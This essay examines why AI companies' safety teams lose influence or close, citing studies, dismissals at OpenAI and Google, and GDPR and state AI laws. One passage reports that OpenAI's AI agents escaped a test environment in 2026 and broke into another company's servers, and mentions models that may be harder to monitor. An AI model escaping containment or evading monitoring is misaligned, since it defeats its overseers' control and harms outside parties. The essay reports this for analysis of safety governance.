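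A safety team can suffer even if the company reorganises only the teams around it. Suppose it has a good contact in each of 20 product teams, and every reorganisation replaces 40% of them. After three reorganisations, about as many as Meta's AI teams went through in roughly three years, only about four of the original contacts remain. Although the safety team's members, budget and reporting line haven't changed, it has lost most of its ability to get anything done.

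Poor documentation makes the problem worse. Several ethics workers struggled to collect basic information about their companies' models because the original developers had left and nobody fully understood how the systems worked. A safety team in this position has to study an old product again before it can ask for a change.

This account is plausible, but the evidence for it is thinner than the evidence on launches and metrics. Several people told Ali and colleagues about frequent reorganisations, but the detailed story comes from one intern, and a change of boss would disrupt a three-month visitor most. Neither Ali and colleagues nor Ahlawat and colleagues compared companies that reorganise often with companies that rarely do. A reorganisation can also help a safety team, for example by removing a manager who ignored it.

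Some safety teams reduced their dependence on individual friendships by giving each product team a named contact and agreeing in writing how to work together. A written agreement is more likely than an informal one to survive a change of manager, but only if the new manager has some reason to honour it.

### Whether alignment and evaluation teams do better

Most of this research concerns responsible AI teams, whose results are unusually hard to measure. When ethics workers gave engineers tools for checking fairness, the engineers asked what score they had to reach, such as 80% or 85%. Often nobody could tell them, because neither law nor research had settled what counted as fair.

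A team that tests for dangerous capabilities can often give a clearer answer. It can report that a model found a certain number of software vulnerabilities or crossed a threshold in the company's safety framework. Alignment researchers can show that a training method made a model less likely to deceive its users. Both kinds of team might therefore suffer less from the metrics problem.

No good study has tested whether measurable results give a safety team more influence or help it last. Deng and colleagues point out that researchers have hardly examined responsible AI work at frontier companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind. Individual cases suggest that measurable results give a team a firmer place in the release process but don't help the team last longer. OpenAI's rules require test results before it launches a frontier model, which is more than many responsible AI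 teams have achieved, but its testers had only one week for GPT-4o.

OpenAI's Superalignment team did not last as long as either of Meta's two responsible AI teams, and neither did its Preparedness team, if that team did close. The teams differ in company as well as in kind of work, so this is weak evidence that evaluation and alignment teams are more likely to be closed than responsible AI teams, though it gives no support to the opposite view.

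Tests with measurable results also leave some important questions open. Anthropic's biological tests, for example, couldn't settle how dangerous its models were. An evaluation score shows what a model can do under test, but an evaluation team, like a responsible AI team, can seldom say how many attacks it has prevented. A company may also favour evidence it can count, as OpenAI did when it released the sycophantic version of GPT-4o despite its expert testers' unease.

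### Safety metrics and box-ticking

One remedy is to give safety its own metrics. Someone once told a trust-and-safety worker that everything would change if the chief executive made ethics part of a North Star metric. Two studies cited by Deng and colleagues offer some support for this. In both, good documentation had become part of some practitioners' performance targets, which motivated them to keep doing a tedious job that earlier staff had often neglected.

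But a metric can also replace the work. Practitioners in several studies feared that lack of time was turning their reviews into "check-the-box" exercises. In one study, people applied every fairness measure in a software package without understanding what each one meant, then used the results to argue that their model was fair. At one company, an ethics team added a fairness score to the system that engineers used to compare versions of a product, but a team member told Ahlawat and colleagues that including the score did not ensure that people would act on it.

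The two-task model also predicts this problem within safety work. If a company rewards its evaluators for the number of tests they complete before a launch, they have a reason to run 50 familiar tests instead of spending a week on one strange result, even though that result may be more important. The company would then have a better safety score but might know less about its model.

Safety metrics therefore seem most useful when they make somebody look more closely. Interviewees told Ali and colleagues that a checklist might not change a product by itself but could alert expert reviewers, who would then talk to the product team. A few companies went further and required an impact assessment at the start of development. If the assessment identified a sensitive use, a committee had to review and approve the product. Only a small minority of interviewees described this system, but most of them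 liked it.

Required reviews can preserve some precautions despite launch deadlines. At companies with more established procedures, teams went through a responsible AI review alongside their reviews for privacy, security and accessibility. Teams expected this review, so they had to think about possible harms in advance. Safety staff could require essential changes before release and schedule less urgent ones for later.

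A required review can still become a formality if nobody reads the results critically. At some companies, senior leaders questioned the criteria behind an evaluation and pointed out data that a product team might have cherry-picked. A team that expects such questions has a reason to test properly, even if none of its own targets cover safety.

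## Resignations, dismissals and the loss of senior backers

A safety team with no authority over other departments depends on a senior backer who has that authority to get it computing power, a place at the launch meeting and a hearing from the chief executive. If the backer falls out with the other executives, the team may lose all of this before anyone resigns. Members who joined because they expected to have influence then start to leave. Managers see little point in rebuilding a shrinking group and eventually move the few who remain to other teams, which by then they can truthfully describe as a minor reorganization.

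### Exit and voice

In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), the economist Albert Hirschman wrote that people can respond to an organisation's decline by leaving, which he called exit, or by objecting from inside, which he called voice. Employers listen more carefully to someone who might leave, so the possibility of exit strengthens voice. But the people who care most about quality are often the first to go, and those who stay then lose their best advocates.

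A few departures can also set off many more. Suppose a team has ten members, and the first leaves for a better-paid job. The second will stay only with at least nine colleagues, the third only with at least eight, and so on down to the tenth, who needs just one. After the first departure, each remaining member has eight colleagues, so the second resigns, then the third, and so on until nobody is left. If the third member had needed only five colleagues, the departures would have stopped with eight people still on the team. Two teams with almost the same level of discontent can therefore lose very different numbers of people, and a mass departure doesn't prove that most members were unhappy beforehand.

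A threat to leave works best when many people make it together. After OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023, 91% of the company's 770 employees threatened to quit unless he returned, according to *Can Generative AI be Egalitarian?* (Feldman, Foulds and Pan, 2025). He was back within days. Safety staff can't easily do the same because there are few of them. In 2026, about 200 people worked on safety at OpenAI, less than 5% of its workforce, although some would have been hard to replace.

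### Google's Ethical AI team

Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell led Google's Ethical AI team, which studied bias and other social harms. In 2020 they worked on a paper criticising large language models, which Google was building. The paper covered the energy used in training, biased data and people's tendency to see intelligence in fluent text. A Google manager told the Google researchers to retract the paper or remove their names.

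Gebru asked Google for an explanation and offered to resign at a later date if it refused. Google refused and accepted her resignation with immediate effect, which Gebru called a firing. Jeff Dean, who then ran Google's AI research, told staff that the paper had ignored too much relevant work. About two months later, Google fired Mitchell, citing breaches of its code of conduct and security rules.

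Gebru's account of who ended the job seems closer to the truth, because she had offered to leave later, on certain conditions, rather than immediately. Her threat to leave also failed, because Google preferred losing her to explaining its decision.

Mitchell's case is harder to judge because she may have both broken a rule and been an unwelcome critic. Feldman and colleagues suspect from the timing that Google was looking for a reason to dismiss her. That is possible, but Google said she had moved confidential documents out of the company, which many employers would treat as grounds for dismissal whatever the employee's opinions.

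The team's senior backer, Samy Bengio, also lost standing. He was the research manager above Gebru and had publicly supported her. In February 2021, Google put the team under another executive, Marian Croak, and Bengio resigned that April. Google kept the team, but without the two people who had built it or the manager who had defended it, so its survival is little evidence of its influence.

### OpenAI in 2024

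Ilya Sutskever, the Superalignment team's most powerful supporter, lost his standing at OpenAI after voting to remove Altman. He and his co-leader, Jan Leike, resigned in May 2024. Sutskever said he was "confident" that OpenAI would build artificial general intelligence safely, while Leike described a long disagreement with the company's leaders over priorities, as Goldman and Kahn (2024) reported in *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized ‘shiny products’ over AI safety*.

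Other researchers followed. Daniel Kokotajlo, who had worked on governance at OpenAI and quit in April, estimated that only about 16 of the roughly 30 people who had worked on the safety of artificial general intelligence there remained by August. In Goldman (2024), *Exodus at OpenAI*, he described the departures as people "individually giving up". He also complained that OpenAI's communications and lobbying staff had gained influence over what researchers could publish about the risks.

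The estimate of 14 departures comes from one former employee, Kokotajlo, but it is plausible. Goldman names ten others who had left, and they would make up most of the 14 if Kokotajlo counted them all. The reasons for the departures are less certain. Kokotajlo said he couldn't speak for everyone, and John Schulman, a co-founder who moved to Anthropic that August, wrote that he was not leaving for lack of support for alignment research. OpenAI told Fortune that it was proud of its safety record and agreed that rigorous debate about the risks was crucial.

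Some of the researchers who stayed moved to teams where they could continue similar work, so part of the function survived, but without the two leaders who had argued for it. The 14 who left did so one at a time. If they had instead gone to Altman together and named their conditions for staying, they might have got something in return.

### Restraints on speaking

Until May 2024, OpenAI asked departing employees to sign an agreement never to criticise the company or reveal that the agreement existed. Anyone who refused risked losing vested equity, the stake in the company they had already earned. Kokotajlo refused to sign, although he said the equity made up most of his family's wealth.

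The journalist Kelsey Piper revealed the terms in Vox that month. OpenAI replied that it had never cancelled anyone's vested equity. It told current and former employees that it never would, whatever they had signed, and it changed its documents. This was a real improvement, but the old terms could have kept people quiet even if OpenAI never enforced them, because no employee could be sure that it wouldn't. Shares in a private company are also worth much less to someone who can't sell them, and critics asked whether OpenAI could exclude former employees from the share sales it arranged. The company answered only by repeating that it would not cancel their equity.

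These terms make statements from that period hard to interpret. If criticism could have cost people who had just left a lot of money, their praise is weak evidence, and their silence is even weaker evidence.

Confidentiality agreements remained, and these cover test results, launch plans and internal messages rather than opinions, which non-disparagement clauses cover. A former employee can now call OpenAI reckless but usually can't publish the document that would show it, except in disclosures that whistleblower law protects. In June 2024, 11 current and former OpenAI employees and two from Google DeepMind complained in an open letter that confidentiality agreements stopped them from warning the public. Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* objected that the signatories offered few details. The objection is reasonable, but people bound by confidentiality could have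 offered few details even if their concerns were serious.

Some researchers leave partly to speak publicly. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of deep learning, quit Google in 2023 so that he could talk freely about the dangers of AI. He reached a large audience but gave up whatever influence he had over the company's decisions.

### The dismissals of autumn 2026

Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three members of its safety staff: Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. The dismissals followed an incident that July in which OpenAI's AI agents escaped from a test environment and broke into another company's servers. Korbak and Balesni had worked on the investigation into it, and Korbak was the technical contact for METR, the outside evaluator OpenAI had brought in.

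OpenAI said it had found violations of "clear policies on handling sensitive information" (CBS News, *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"*, 2026). It told Forlini there had been a pattern of misconduct but didn't disclose the details (*Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, 2026). The company said the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" (ABC News, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, 2026).

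The three replied on 8 October with a letter to OpenAI's safety committees, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own* (Korbak, Wang and Balesni). They denied leaking to The Information, which had reported that OpenAI's new models might be harder to monitor. Their accounts of the individual cases differ:

- Korbak was told, only verbally, that the problem was how he had communicated with METR. He replied that talking to METR was his job.
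- Wang was told that she had accessed an executive's email. She said OpenAI had given her the access for recruiting and had failed to remove it when she asked. When she opened a sensitive message by accident, she told the executive within minutes.
- Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to keep AI models' reasoning open to monitoring. He said that board members and senior executives knew about this, and that he had removed sensitive details before sharing documents.

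The letter favours its writers, but it contains claims that OpenAI could check, such as Wang's requests to the IT department. OpenAI has released much less that outsiders can check, though it may have good legal or privacy reasons.

The two sides disagree most directly about the rules. OpenAI calls its policies clear, but Korbak and colleagues wrote that the company was still developing the rules for the investigation while they worked on it. The board's Safety and Security Committee could compare the date of each written rule with the date of each alleged violation. It could also check whether OpenAI dismisses product engineers for similar breaches. If OpenAI usually only warns them, the three would have a strong case that their safety work had counted against them.

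Even consistent enforcement of rules on sharing information could affect safety staff more than others. Their work includes sharing information with outside evaluators, so they have many more opportunities to break such rules. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a Superalignment researcher whom OpenAI dismissed in 2024 over an alleged leak, said he had shared a planning document with outside researchers after removing what he considered sensitive. *OpenAI #8*, by the blogger thezvi, discusses his account.

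OpenAI also fired a top safety executive early in 2026 who had opposed its plan to allow AI erotica in ChatGPT, according to KFGO's *At OpenAI, alarm bells came from three different employees this week*. OpenAI said she had discriminated against a male colleague, an allegation she called "absolutely false". In all these cases the company cites the employee's conduct, while critics suspect the employee's opinions mattered more. Repeated disputes are a reason for an independent body to look at the evidence, but they don't prove that the stated reason for any particular dismissal was a pretext.

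The dismissals could make OpenAI employees less willing to raise concerns, whatever the true reason for them. A researcher who doesn't know what is allowed will probably share less with METR and hesitate to send a blunt memo. Korbak and colleagues therefore asked OpenAI to clarify how employees may work with outside safety organisations. That would take the company very little effort and would help even if all three dismissals were justified.

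So far there is little direct evidence that the remaining staff are afraid, since the warning comes from people who no longer work there. Before the dismissals, 394 OpenAI employees signed a petition called Pacing the Frontier, so many were then willing to put their names to a public position on the speed of AI development. If a similar petition drew far fewer signatures, that would be decent evidence that staff had become more afraid.

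### Whether to stay or leave

Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic on 8 September 2026 after three years there and at OpenAI. He had worked on pretraining, the first and largest stage of training a model, and was not on a safety team. In his resignation thread, he accused both companies of racing to build self-improving superintelligence. He thought many people at OpenAI had not really taken in what was at stake, and that Anthropic's staff understood the danger but believed they had to build superintelligence first because nobody else would act responsibly.

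Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was right about the danger. He put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10% and admitted that Anthropic had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence, although he believed the company was trying its best. The two hardly disagreed about the facts, but Stanciuc (2026) observes in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* that Hubinger found the argument about rivals a good enough reason to keep working there, while Coxon did not.

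Joe Benton, whom Hubinger had managed, left Anthropic's safety team in late August, shortly before Coxon resigned. He left to join METR because he doubted that politicians would restrain AI companies while outsiders couldn't see what the companies were doing. In *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable*, Benton (2026) describes former colleagues who feel trapped because less conscientious people will replace them if they stop, but they may take part in enormous harm if they continue.

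David Robinson led the writing of safety reports for 12 OpenAI launches before he quit, according to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026). In an Atlantic essay that October, he criticized how the company works from day to day, arguing that it finds problems by trial and error and then improves its protections, which "guarantees periodic failures". Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026) quotes him as arguing that these failures grow as the models become more capable. OpenAI replied that it keeps strengthening its safety and security practices. This doesn't really answer Robinson, because a company can improve its protections after every failure and still have larger failures each year.

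A few days later, the deep-learning pioneer Yoshua Bengio urged safety-minded staff to leave. *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (Bengio, 2026) argues that safety work inside the companies is not slowing a dangerous race and sometimes conflicts with their main goal of making the next model easier to ship. Bengio concedes that there are real reasons to stay, above all that employees have far more information and resources than the public. He was also recruiting for LawZero, a nonprofit he founded that is trying to build AI that is safe by design. Canada and Germany had just committed more than $200 million to its work. He therefore stands to gain if staff take his advice, but they would also have somewhere to go.

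The effect of someone's departure depends largely on who replaces them. Suppose a researcher persuades managers to fix four serious faults a year, and a less experienced successor would persuade them to fix three. If the researcher leaves, one fewer fault is fixed each year, a loss that useful work elsewhere could easily outweigh. If the company leaves the post empty, all four fixes are lost. Managers are more likely to leave a post empty when the team has already lost its backer, so the last people on a failing team may have the strongest reason to stay, even though they are least likely to want to at that point.

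Hirschman also noted that, unlike a customer who gives up a bad brand of coffee, someone who resigns from an organisation can't escape the public harm it causes. People who leave an AI company still have to live with whatever it builds. Hirschman warned that staying to prevent the worst seems more important as things deteriorate, and that this reasoning can keep people in place long after they should have left. Coxon told Time that colleagues had accepted the race as inevitable and simply tried to make their own work as safe as possible.

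The argument for staying at an AI company is strongest for people who can point to something they changed recently. Anthropic's staff discarded three days of training on Mythos Preview when they noticed its odd behaviour, and nobody at LawZero could have done that. The argument is much weaker for someone whose managers routinely refuse their requests for computing power, especially if their research would be just as useful outside. It is mixed for evaluators, who can do similar work at METR with more independence but may get only days with a model they could have studied throughout its training had they stayed.

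### How much the loss of people explains

Safety researchers leave for many of the same reasons as everyone else. AI companies compete hard for staff, and a researcher may want more money, a new problem to work on or a shorter commute. Robinson wrote that after three and a half years he was one of OpenAI's longest-serving employees. This mostly reflects the company's growth rather than high turnover. OpenAI had 770 employees in late 2023 and about 4,500 in July 2026, so even if nobody had left, only 17% could have been there since 2023.

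Kokotajlo's estimate that a group of 30 lost 14 people in eight months suggests more than ordinary turnover. If a quarter of staff normally left each year, the group would have lost about five. But others were leaving too. By September 2024, nine of OpenAI's 11 founders had left or taken long leave, and Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, and two other executives were also leaving. Without attrition figures for OpenAI's other researchers that year, it's impossible to say how many of the extra departures were due to safety.

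Departures can also help safety work at other companies. Leike and Schulman went to Anthropic, which former OpenAI employees had founded, and Sutskever started Safe Superintelligence, a company with the same aim as his old team, so their expertise stayed in the field. The effect on the public depends on whether they have more influence in their new jobs and whether OpenAI, still one of the leading developers, becomes less careful without them.

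People who resign in protest are a poor sample of safety staff. If 40 researchers leave in a year and four publish essays about recklessness, newspapers will cover those four. Those who stay are no more representative, because they include people who think the company is doing well, people who have given up on changing it, and people with a lot of unsold shares. Exit interviews with everyone who leaves, by someone outside the company, would be much better evidence than either group's public statements.

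It can also be hard to tell whether a team failed because its people left or its people left because it was failing. At Superalignment, the loss of influence seems to have come first, with the resignations making it harder to reverse.

OpenAI's Preparedness team shows that a team can outlast its leaders. OpenAI moved the team's first head, Aleksander Mądry, to research on AI reasoning in July 2024, and his successor, Joaquin Quiñonero Candela, later stepped down, according to Obsolete's *Top OpenAI Catastrophic Risk Official Steps Down Abruptly*. The team continued, probably because OpenAI's framework required the team's tests regardless of who led it. The AGI Readiness team had no such role in the release process, and it closed when Miles Brundage left.

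Losing a leader or backer is therefore most dangerous for teams whose work the company can easily do without. Such a loss explains the end of AGI Readiness well and partly explains the end of Superalignment. It explains almost nothing about what happened to Twitter's machine-learning ethics team or Microsoft's Ethics and Society team. Twitter's team lost their jobs in company-wide layoffs, and Microsoft had already moved most of its team's members elsewhere before closing it.

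## Public pressure and legal duties as reasons to keep a team

A company's own safety framework can help keep a team going, but the company can rewrite it, as OpenAI did in 2025 and Anthropic in 2026. Outside pressure is harder for a company to remove. Public anger has pushed many companies to set up safety teams, though it tends to fade. A law lasts longer, but a company may be able to satisfy it with paperwork alone.

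### Why companies found teams they don't empower

In *Institutionalized Organizations*, Meyer and Rowan (1977) argued that organisations create departments partly because outsiders expect a proper organisation to have them, whereas sociologists had previously assumed that the purpose was to coordinate work. Having the expected departments brings legitimacy, which makes it easier to get loans, investment and public support. Meyer and Rowan noted that accountants assign a value to safety departments whether or not these contribute measurably to what the organisation produces.

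The expected structure can interfere with the work. A university that hires a Nobel laureate gains prestige but gets less teaching for its money. Organisations often deal with such conflicts by decoupling, which means keeping the structure visible while daily work continues much as before. Managers inspect the new department's results as little as possible, leave its goals vague and let staff settle clashes informally. This need not involve lying. In Meyer and Rowan's account, staff and outsiders mostly assume in good faith that the department does its job, and they politely overlook signs that it doesn't.

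A corporate AI safety team fits this theory well. Outsiders can see that it exists, who leads it and what it publishes, but they rarely see whether it changed a release. Suppose a team costs $10 million a year and brings the company reputational benefits worth $30 million. Letting it delay one launch would cost another $60 million and add perhaps $5 million in reputational benefits, since few people would hear about the delay. The company would therefore found the team but not give it the power to delay launches. If public interest then faded and the reputational benefits dropped to $8 million, less than the team costs, the company would close it.

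Meyer and Rowan were thinking largely of schools, hospitals and government agencies, whose results are hard to judge. They expected tighter control where customers can easily evaluate the product. An AI company's customers find out within hours whether a model writes good code, but they can't tell how likely it is to help someone make a weapon. Decoupling should therefore be more common in safety work than in the rest of the company.

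The theory that companies keep these teams for show is harder to reconcile with teams that embarrassed their employers. Twitter's machine-learning ethics team, for example, published evidence that the company's ranking system favoured right-wing politicians. Candour can also be good publicity, but a company that wanted only publicity could have found a less risky way to get it.

### Two kinds of decoupling

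In *From Smoke and Mirrors to Walking the Talk*, Bromley and Powell (2012) distinguish two gaps. In a gap between policy and practice, an organisation doesn't do what it promised. In a gap between means and ends, it does what it promised, but the work has little to do with the intended result.

OpenAI's pledge of computing power for aligning superintelligence looks like the first kind, because the Superalignment team apparently never got close to the promised share. The fairness score that one company added to its engineers' software is closer to the second, because the company did measure fairness, but engineers could ignore the score and no product had to change.

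An inspector can find the first gap by comparing the promise with the records. The second is much harder to find because the records are in order. Bromley and Powell think the second has become more common and more important as outsiders demand that organisations prove they follow their own policies. Ali and colleagues thought AI ethics was likely to have this second gap, partly because its results are so hard to measure.

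Bromley and Powell expect that when nobody can tell whether the work achieves its purpose, the organisation will develop a more complicated structure, keep reforming itself, and divert resources from its main goals. The repeated reforms they predict might help explain why companies reorganise safety work so often. If there is no good evidence that the present arrangement works, a new executive can always argue for a different one. Nobody has tested this explanation on AI companies, which also reorganise teams whose results are easy to measure.

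Some organisations do more than their policies require. Desai (2026) argues in *Decoupling in a Different Way* that an organisation may avoid writing a formal policy for something it visibly does, because a policy would raise expectations and make the practice harder to abandon. Data on community policing from a nationwide panel of law enforcement agencies supported this. Anthropic restricted Claude Mythos Preview although its written policy didn't require it to. This fits the pattern, but Anthropic may not have foreseen the situation when it wrote the policy.

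### Four reasons for founding a team

The first wave of teams followed a collapse in public trust. Ali and colleagues recall the scandal over Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy that exploited Facebook users' data, and the hearings at which members of Congress questioned technology executives. The Financial Times chose "techlash" as the word that best summed up 2018. Companies responded by publishing ethical principles, hiring experts and releasing software for checking fairness. Critics soon accused them of "ethics washing", meaning that they exaggerated their interest in ethical AI to protect their reputations.

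Meta founded Responsible Innovation in 2018 and its Responsible AI team in 2019, the year Microsoft set up its Office of Responsible AI. These dates fit a reputational motive, but they also fit at least three other plausible ones. Some executives may have sincerely wanted safer products, and some companies may have wanted to attract researchers who cared about safety or to prepare for regulation. The motives would be easier to tell apart by what companies did later.

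| Main reason for the team | When public attention falls | Greatest danger to the team |
|---|---|---|
| Reputation | The company cuts the team but keeps its published principles | The public loses interest |
| An executive's convictions | Little changes | The executive leaves or loses power |
| Recruitment | Little changes while researchers are scarce | Hiring slows |
| Expected regulation | The company keeps staff who deal with rules and regulators | Lawmakers give up or pass a weak law |

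The closures of 2022 and 2023 don't fit any one row. Twitter's team lost their jobs when the company changed owners, which is closest to the loss of a sympathetic executive. Microsoft closed the team that helped designers and kept the office that wrote its rules, as a company expecting regulation would. A company worried about its reputation might have made the same choice, because published rules are what the public sees.

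The reputational account does not easily explain when companies cut their teams. Microsoft closed Ethics and Society in March 2023 and Meta dispersed its Responsible AI team that November, when AI was getting more public attention than ever. The account holds only if interest in bias and privacy had fallen even as interest in AI grew. *Strategies for Increasing Corporate Responsible AI Prioritization* (Wang, Datta and Dickerson, 2024) offers a little evidence for this. The study is based on interviews with 16 people at 13 companies in the summer of 2023. One interviewee thought responsible AI was becoming less fashionable. Another said that generative AI had made more people see why responsible AI mattered but had given even more momentum to the business side.

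Lack of money explains some of the cuts without any change in motives. Three of the interviewees described hiring freezes or heavier workloads in the recent downturn, which made responsible AI work easier to neglect. Five said the work had received more resources in good times. Meta closed Responsible Innovation just after reporting a fall in revenue, which may be enough to explain the closure without any fading of public interest.

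The evidence for sincere conviction is mostly anecdotal but hard to dismiss. One interviewee's chief executive became interested after attending an academic conference on fairness in AI. Wang and colleagues found that one person's wishes were enough only if that person had great power, or if the company was small and its leaders agreed. Superalignment's trouble at OpenAI after Ilya Sutskever lost his standing matches the prediction in the second row of the table.

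Of the reasons to keep a safety team, recruitment has the least direct evidence. Some safety researchers have changed companies on principle, including several who left OpenAI for Anthropic, so a good safety team should help a company hire. But no study has measured how many researchers a company loses when it closes its safety team.

### How teams win support

All 16 interviewees named bad publicity as a major reason for companies to take responsible AI seriously. Six found it useful to have a list of other companies' failures ready, and one called such examples the most effective argument. Praise had little effect, except for one public ethics award that the winning company then felt it had to live up to.

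Fear of publicity can also lead companies to hide the work. One company was doing responsible AI work but wouldn't talk about it or introduce anything visible, because journalists might criticise the attempt. Such a team contributes nothing to the company's reputation, so if it survives, the company must value it for some other reason.

When large technology companies closed their responsible AI teams, teams elsewhere sometimes benefited. Seven interviewees said publicity about companies mistreating or dropping such teams had encouraged other companies to set themselves apart. A smaller company that can't afford the computing power to compete on generative AI can still compete on responsibility. One interviewee warned that this takes little effort, because nobody agrees on how much responsibility work is enough.

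Regulation was the other leading motive. Nearly every interviewee mentioned legal compliance, and companies sometimes acted before a law existed. One interviewee in finance said their company already followed stricter rules than the law required, in case the law changed. Another thought that voluntary action might persuade regulators to leave companies alone, and that if companies failed to act, the resulting rules could be harder to meet. But a third pointed out that a company might build an expensive system and then the eventual law might require something different.

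Practitioners in several of the studies that Deng and colleagues reviewed presented responsible AI as a condition of doing business in regulated markets, not as an optional ethical project. This argument worked best at companies whose legal and compliance departments already had influence, so it is more useful to a safety team at a bank than to one at a start-up with few legal staff.

Wang and colleagues found most of their interviewees through personal networks, social media and referrals, and asked specifically about successes. Two of the three authors also worked for a company in the responsible AI business. The interviews are a good guide to which arguments practitioners think have worked, but they don't reliably show how often those arguments fail.

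### Data protection officers

European privacy law is an example of a legislature making companies keep someone whose job is to object. Since 2018, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has required every public authority, except courts acting in their judicial role, to appoint a data protection officer. The same rule applies to any organisation whose core activities involve monitoring people or handling sensitive data, such as criminal records, on a large scale.

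The officer advises the organisation on its legal duties, monitors whether it meets them and deals with the regulator. Article 38, *Position of the data protection officer*, covers several of the weaknesses that have troubled AI safety teams:

- The organisation must provide the resources the officer needs, as well as access to its data and its processing operations.
- Nobody may instruct the officer how to carry out the job.
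- The organisation may not dismiss or penalise the officer for doing it.
- The officer reports directly to the highest level of management.

The organisation must also involve the officer "properly and in a timely manner" in every issue that concerns personal data. An AI company under an equivalent rule could hardly refuse its safety researchers nearly all the computing power they needed, or show testers a finished model only a week before launch. But the officer can't block a decision, and managers may reject the advice, though they then risk a fine if the officer was right about the law.

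The protection from dismissal has limits. In *X-FAB Dresden GmbH & Co. KG v FC* (2023), the EU's Court of Justice considered a German company that had removed its data protection officer. The company argued that the post conflicted with his role as chair of the works council, which represents employees. The court explained that the GDPR forbids dismissal for reasons connected with the officer's tasks. Countries may go further, as Germany does by requiring just cause for any dismissal, but they may not protect an officer who is no longer qualified or whose conflict of interest prevents independent work.

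Under a similar rule for AI safety staff, a company that wanted to remove a troublesome head of safety could still cite a leak, a conflict of interest or poor work, and a court would have to decide whether that was the real reason. The three safety researchers whom OpenAI dismissed in 2026 would still have had to dispute the facts, but they could have done so before a judge, with a legal right to keep their jobs if they won.

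The best evidence on how the system works is *Designation and Position of Data Protection Officers* (2024), a report by the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national privacy regulators. For the investigation it describes, 25 authorities contacted 61,962 organisations and officers and received 17,490 replies. Only 12 organisations admitted to having no officer when the law required one, and some of those said that their officer had quit and they couldn't find another. By 2023, more than 700,000 organisations had registered an officer, so the law succeeded in creating the post.

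The GDPR was less successful in giving data protection officers influence. Simmons & Simmons' *EDPB Review of compliance with GDPR obligations relating to DPOs* (2024), a law firm's summary, says that officers generally had the necessary skills and clearly defined tasks, but that many problems remained, including too few resources, a lack of independence and employers who didn't give officers all the tasks the law prescribes. The EDPB also found that some officers weren't reporting to top management, although the law explicitly requires it.

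Actual compliance may be worse. Organisations supplied 86% of the replies, and the EDPB acknowledges that they may have described their compliance more favourably than their officers would have. Answers were also more positive in countries where the authority ran formal investigations than in those with large anonymous surveys. The samples differed in other ways, but companies could well be more honest when they answer anonymously.

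The GDPR can also require an organisation to have a data protection officer, but it does not require a team. The officer may work part-time, have other duties, serve several organisations or be an outside contractor. This is sensible for a small clinic, but a large company that wanted to do the minimum could try it too. It would still have to show that the officer had enough time and support.

### The EU code, SB 53 and the RAISE Act

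Three sets of rules now apply similar ideas to frontier AI, in varying detail. The EU published its code of practice for general-purpose AI in July 2025 to help companies comply with its AI Act. California enacted SB 53 that September, and New York enacted the RAISE Act in December.

| | EU code of practice | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Responsibility | Separate roles for oversight, managing risk, monitoring and assurance | Company describes its own governance in a published framework | Broadly follows California |
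| Resources | Enough staff, money, information and computing power for the risk | No minimum | No minimum |
| Whistleblowers | Signatories promise not to retaliate | Legal protection and an anonymous channel | No section of its own |
| Position in late 2026 | Voluntary, but EU enforcement of the underlying Act was due to begin in August 2026 | Took effect in January 2026 | Due to take effect in January 2027 |

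The EU code comes closest to Article 38. A company can satisfy the code's section on responsibility by, among other things, having a senior executive monitor how it manages severe risks, provided that this executive doesn't also run research or product development. OpenAI's merger put safety teams under a vice president who also leads research, so OpenAI would need someone else to do the monitoring if it used this route. The code also mentions computing power, which Superalignment lacked, but the company is the first to judge how much is "enough for the risk".

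Signing the code is voluntary. A company that refuses, as Meta did, still has to comply with the AI Act but can choose another way to show that it does.

SB 53 leaves more to the company. A large developer must publish a safety framework and follow it. The state can seek up to $1 million for each violation, so breaking published promises can cost a company money for the first time. But the company may change its framework if it publishes the new version with its reasons. The penalty is also small compared with the $60 million cost of a three-week delay in the earlier example. The law doesn't specify how many people must work on safety or whom they should report to.

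SB 53's whistleblower section does more for staff, by protecting employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. Their employer may not retaliate against them for reporting a violation of the law, or a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk, to the state attorney general, a federal authority or a suitable person inside the company. They need reasonable cause to believe what they report, but not proof. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel for reports and keep the employee informed of their response.

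These protections have gaps. This section doesn't protect a researcher who takes a concern to a newspaper or to an outside evaluator such as METR, or an engineer who discovers a danger but doesn't work on safety. It also doesn't help someone whose managers ignore a reasonable request for more testing, because an ordinary disagreement about a launch may not involve a violation or a catastrophic danger.

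New York's law adds a 72-hour deadline for reporting serious incidents and a state office to oversee developers. It would do little directly to raise a safety team's standing. But someone has to investigate an incident by then, and a company that has dispersed its experts may struggle to do so.

The state laws may also not last. In December 2025, President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. A company that keeps a safety team only because of SB 53 would no longer have a reason to keep it if a challenge to that law succeeded.

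### What happens when somebody is responsible

The best evidence on assigned responsibility comes from efforts to promote more women and Black employees to management. *Best Practices or Best Guesses?* (Kalev, Dobbin and Kelly, 2006) followed 708 American workplaces between 1971 and 2002. It combined the workforce figures that employers must send to the federal government with a survey of when each workplace introduced various diversity programmes.

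Some of these programmes made a committee or a full-time employee responsible for progress. Others tried to change managers' behaviour through training or by including diversity in their performance reviews. The table gives each group's average share of management jobs just before a workplace adopted a programme and the estimated share with the programme.

| Programme | White women | Black women | Black men |
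|---|---|---|---|
| Diversity committee | 23.0% → 26.2% | 1.4% → 1.8% | 2.0% → 2.2% |
| Full-time diversity staff | 15.7% → 17.1% | 1.4% → 1.6% | 2.1% → 2.4% |
| Diversity training | 19.4% → 19.4% | 1.7% → 1.6% | 2.2% → 2.3% |
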